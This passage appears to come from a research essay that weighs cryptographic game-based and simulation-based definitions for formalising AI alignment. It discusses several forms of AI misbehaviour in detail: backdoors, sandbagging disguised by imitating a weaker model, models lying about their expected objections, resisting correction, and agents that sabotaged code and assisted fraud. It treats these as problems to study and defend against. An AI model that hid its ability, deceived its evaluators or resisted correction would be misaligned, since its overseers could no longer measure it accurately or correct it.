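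A possible formal version measures how much of the achievable value an AI would produce with unlimited computing power. But this removes difficulties that matter in practice, such as an imperfect understanding of the user, so a system could score perfectly and still go wrong on a real computer. Another version could assume perfect information about the user and require the best decisions according to the user's preferences. "Preferences" would then have to include what the user would want after learning and thinking more, which nobody has defined. The ARC researcher describes a similar gap. ARC's methods need a mathematical function, however slow to compute, that scores a model's behaviour, and he considers the search for one the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

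A game might separate mistakes from bad intent:

1. The challenger gives the model a task and records what it does.
2. It returns the model to its earlier state and asks whether the user would object to that action.
3. The model fails if it predicts an objection but took the action anyway.

The assistant that booked the wrong hotel passes the test because it expected the user to be pleased. But a model that conceals its plans can also lie in step 2. In zero-knowledge proofs, a simulator can extract a secret by rewinding because the protocol requires the other side to prove that it knows the secret, but no comparable requirement makes a model reveal what it expects the user to think.

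### Imitating a trusted person

The simulation-based alternative avoids looking for intent and compares behaviour. Let H be a person or an overseer whom the user trusts. A model is aligned with respect to H if for every efficient environment E, which sets tasks, plays the other people involved and reads the replies,

|Pr[E outputs 1 after dealing with the model] − Pr[E outputs 1 after dealing with H]|

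is negligible. The definition needs no list of failures. If a company is safe with H in some job, it is also safe with the model there, provided that efficient tests can recognise the harms it fears.

However, a model more capable than H fails this definition. If the environment requests a proof that H could not find, the model distinguishes itself from H by finding it. To pass, the model would have to perform as badly as H, so the definition treats concealing ability as ideal behaviour. Taylor and colleagues' red team used this kind of imitation to disguise its sandbagging models, training them to reproduce a weaker model's answers.

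One could compare the model with a stronger reference, such as 1,000 trusted experts who have a year for each reply. This resembles allowing a simulator more computing time, and it similarly weakens the guarantee, which is only that the model does nothing such a group could not have done. Nobody can assemble the group to run the comparison, either. Alternatively, one could require only that the model cause harm no more often than H. A model that is better than H at mathematics could still meet this requirement, but checking it takes a judge of harm, so the definition is again game-based, with H's failure rate as the baseline.

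A flawed reference causes the opposite problem. Suppose H is a conscientious employee who gives in to pressure and reveals a confidential file once in 1,000 conversations. A faithful imitation that has a million conversations a day reveals files about 1,000 times a day. An attacker can also keep starting new conversations until one succeeds, while a real employee would remember the earlier attempts and become suspicious. The company would be relying on an unlimited supply of copies of H with no shared memory, and trusting H is not a reason to trust them. A model that never revealed a file would fail the definition, because a difference of one in 1,000 is not negligible.

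It also matters whose interests the reference serves, because a perfect imitation of someone who pursues their own goals would pursue those goals too and might resist correction. An overseer who acts for the user is a better reference, but the definition then assumes that someone has already found an overseer who understands what the user wants and acts on it.

### Open-ended use and unknown ideals

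The best argument for simulation here is that people use AI models for almost anything. A developer who writes separate games for backdoors, sabotage and sandbagging still has no guarantee about other failures, or about what happens when a model passes its output to other models and tools. This is Canetti's case for composition, and it is stronger for AI models than for key exchange protocols, which have a single purpose.

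But composition preserves only what the ideal permits, so any mistake in the ideal carries over into the composed system. Games require less agreement, since people can agree that an assistant should not delete the files it was asked to repair even if they cannot say what a perfect assistant would do. The backdoor game of Christiano and colleagues requires only that the attacker not change the right answers unnoticed, without specifying what those answers are. This makes games the more practical choice for alignment at present, as long as nobody treats a list of games as complete. Canonical models show that an ideal can work for a narrow task, where the defender can say in advance which models would be acceptable.

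### Obstacles for both styles

Cryptographers design schemes so that breaking them would solve a hard problem. Training, by contrast, chooses a model's weights for performance, and no known hard problem could be solved merely because a model misbehaved. In most of the theorems about backdoors, hardness helps the attacker by protecting the backdoored circuit from every efficient defender. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) likewise uses a hardness assumption to prove that a planted backdoor is undetectable. For networks produced by ordinary training, according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), a full proof of undetectability would probably also require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which nobody has.

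Hardness helps the defender in Kaneko's theorem because it prevents an attacker from installing a rule through labels alone. The mitigators of Goldwasser and colleagues need no hardness assumption because they exploit regularities in the correct answers. Both results give some reason to look for proofs that depend on the task or the training procedure, but neither concerns intent.

Error rates are the next obstacle, because composition adds up the differences between real components and ideal ones. This is harmless when the differences are negligible, but with 100 components and an advantage of 1% each, the bound is 100% and guarantees nothing. That removes the main reason for preferring a simulation-based definition. The definitions for passwords and differential privacy show that a guarantee with a fixed error can still be useful, but someone has to calculate how the error grows in each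 larger system.

Confirming a small error rate also takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million conversations takes about three million independent trials without a failure, and the result covers only the kind of conversation tested. ARC hopes to estimate such rates from the weights, without waiting for a failure to occur. Its method for simple networks estimates their average output more efficiently than sampling does, but the accuracy guarantee is an average over random weights, and trained weights are far from random.

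Finally, a game needs a challenger that can decide who has won. Nobody can program Villa and colleagues' predicate for a good result. When the red team plants an objective, it knows the answer, although AuditBench still relies on a language model to decide whether a guess matches it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as agents. In those cases, nobody had written down an objective for an auditor to find, so people had to judge the behaviour itself.

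Comparing a system with a trusted reference does not require anyone to define harm, but it accounts only for differences that an efficient test can detect. This standard is right for encryption, because a secret is safe if nobody can feasibly extract it. It is insufficient for a model that designs bridges, because the model could introduce a flaw that no efficient test would find but that could still make a bridge collapse.
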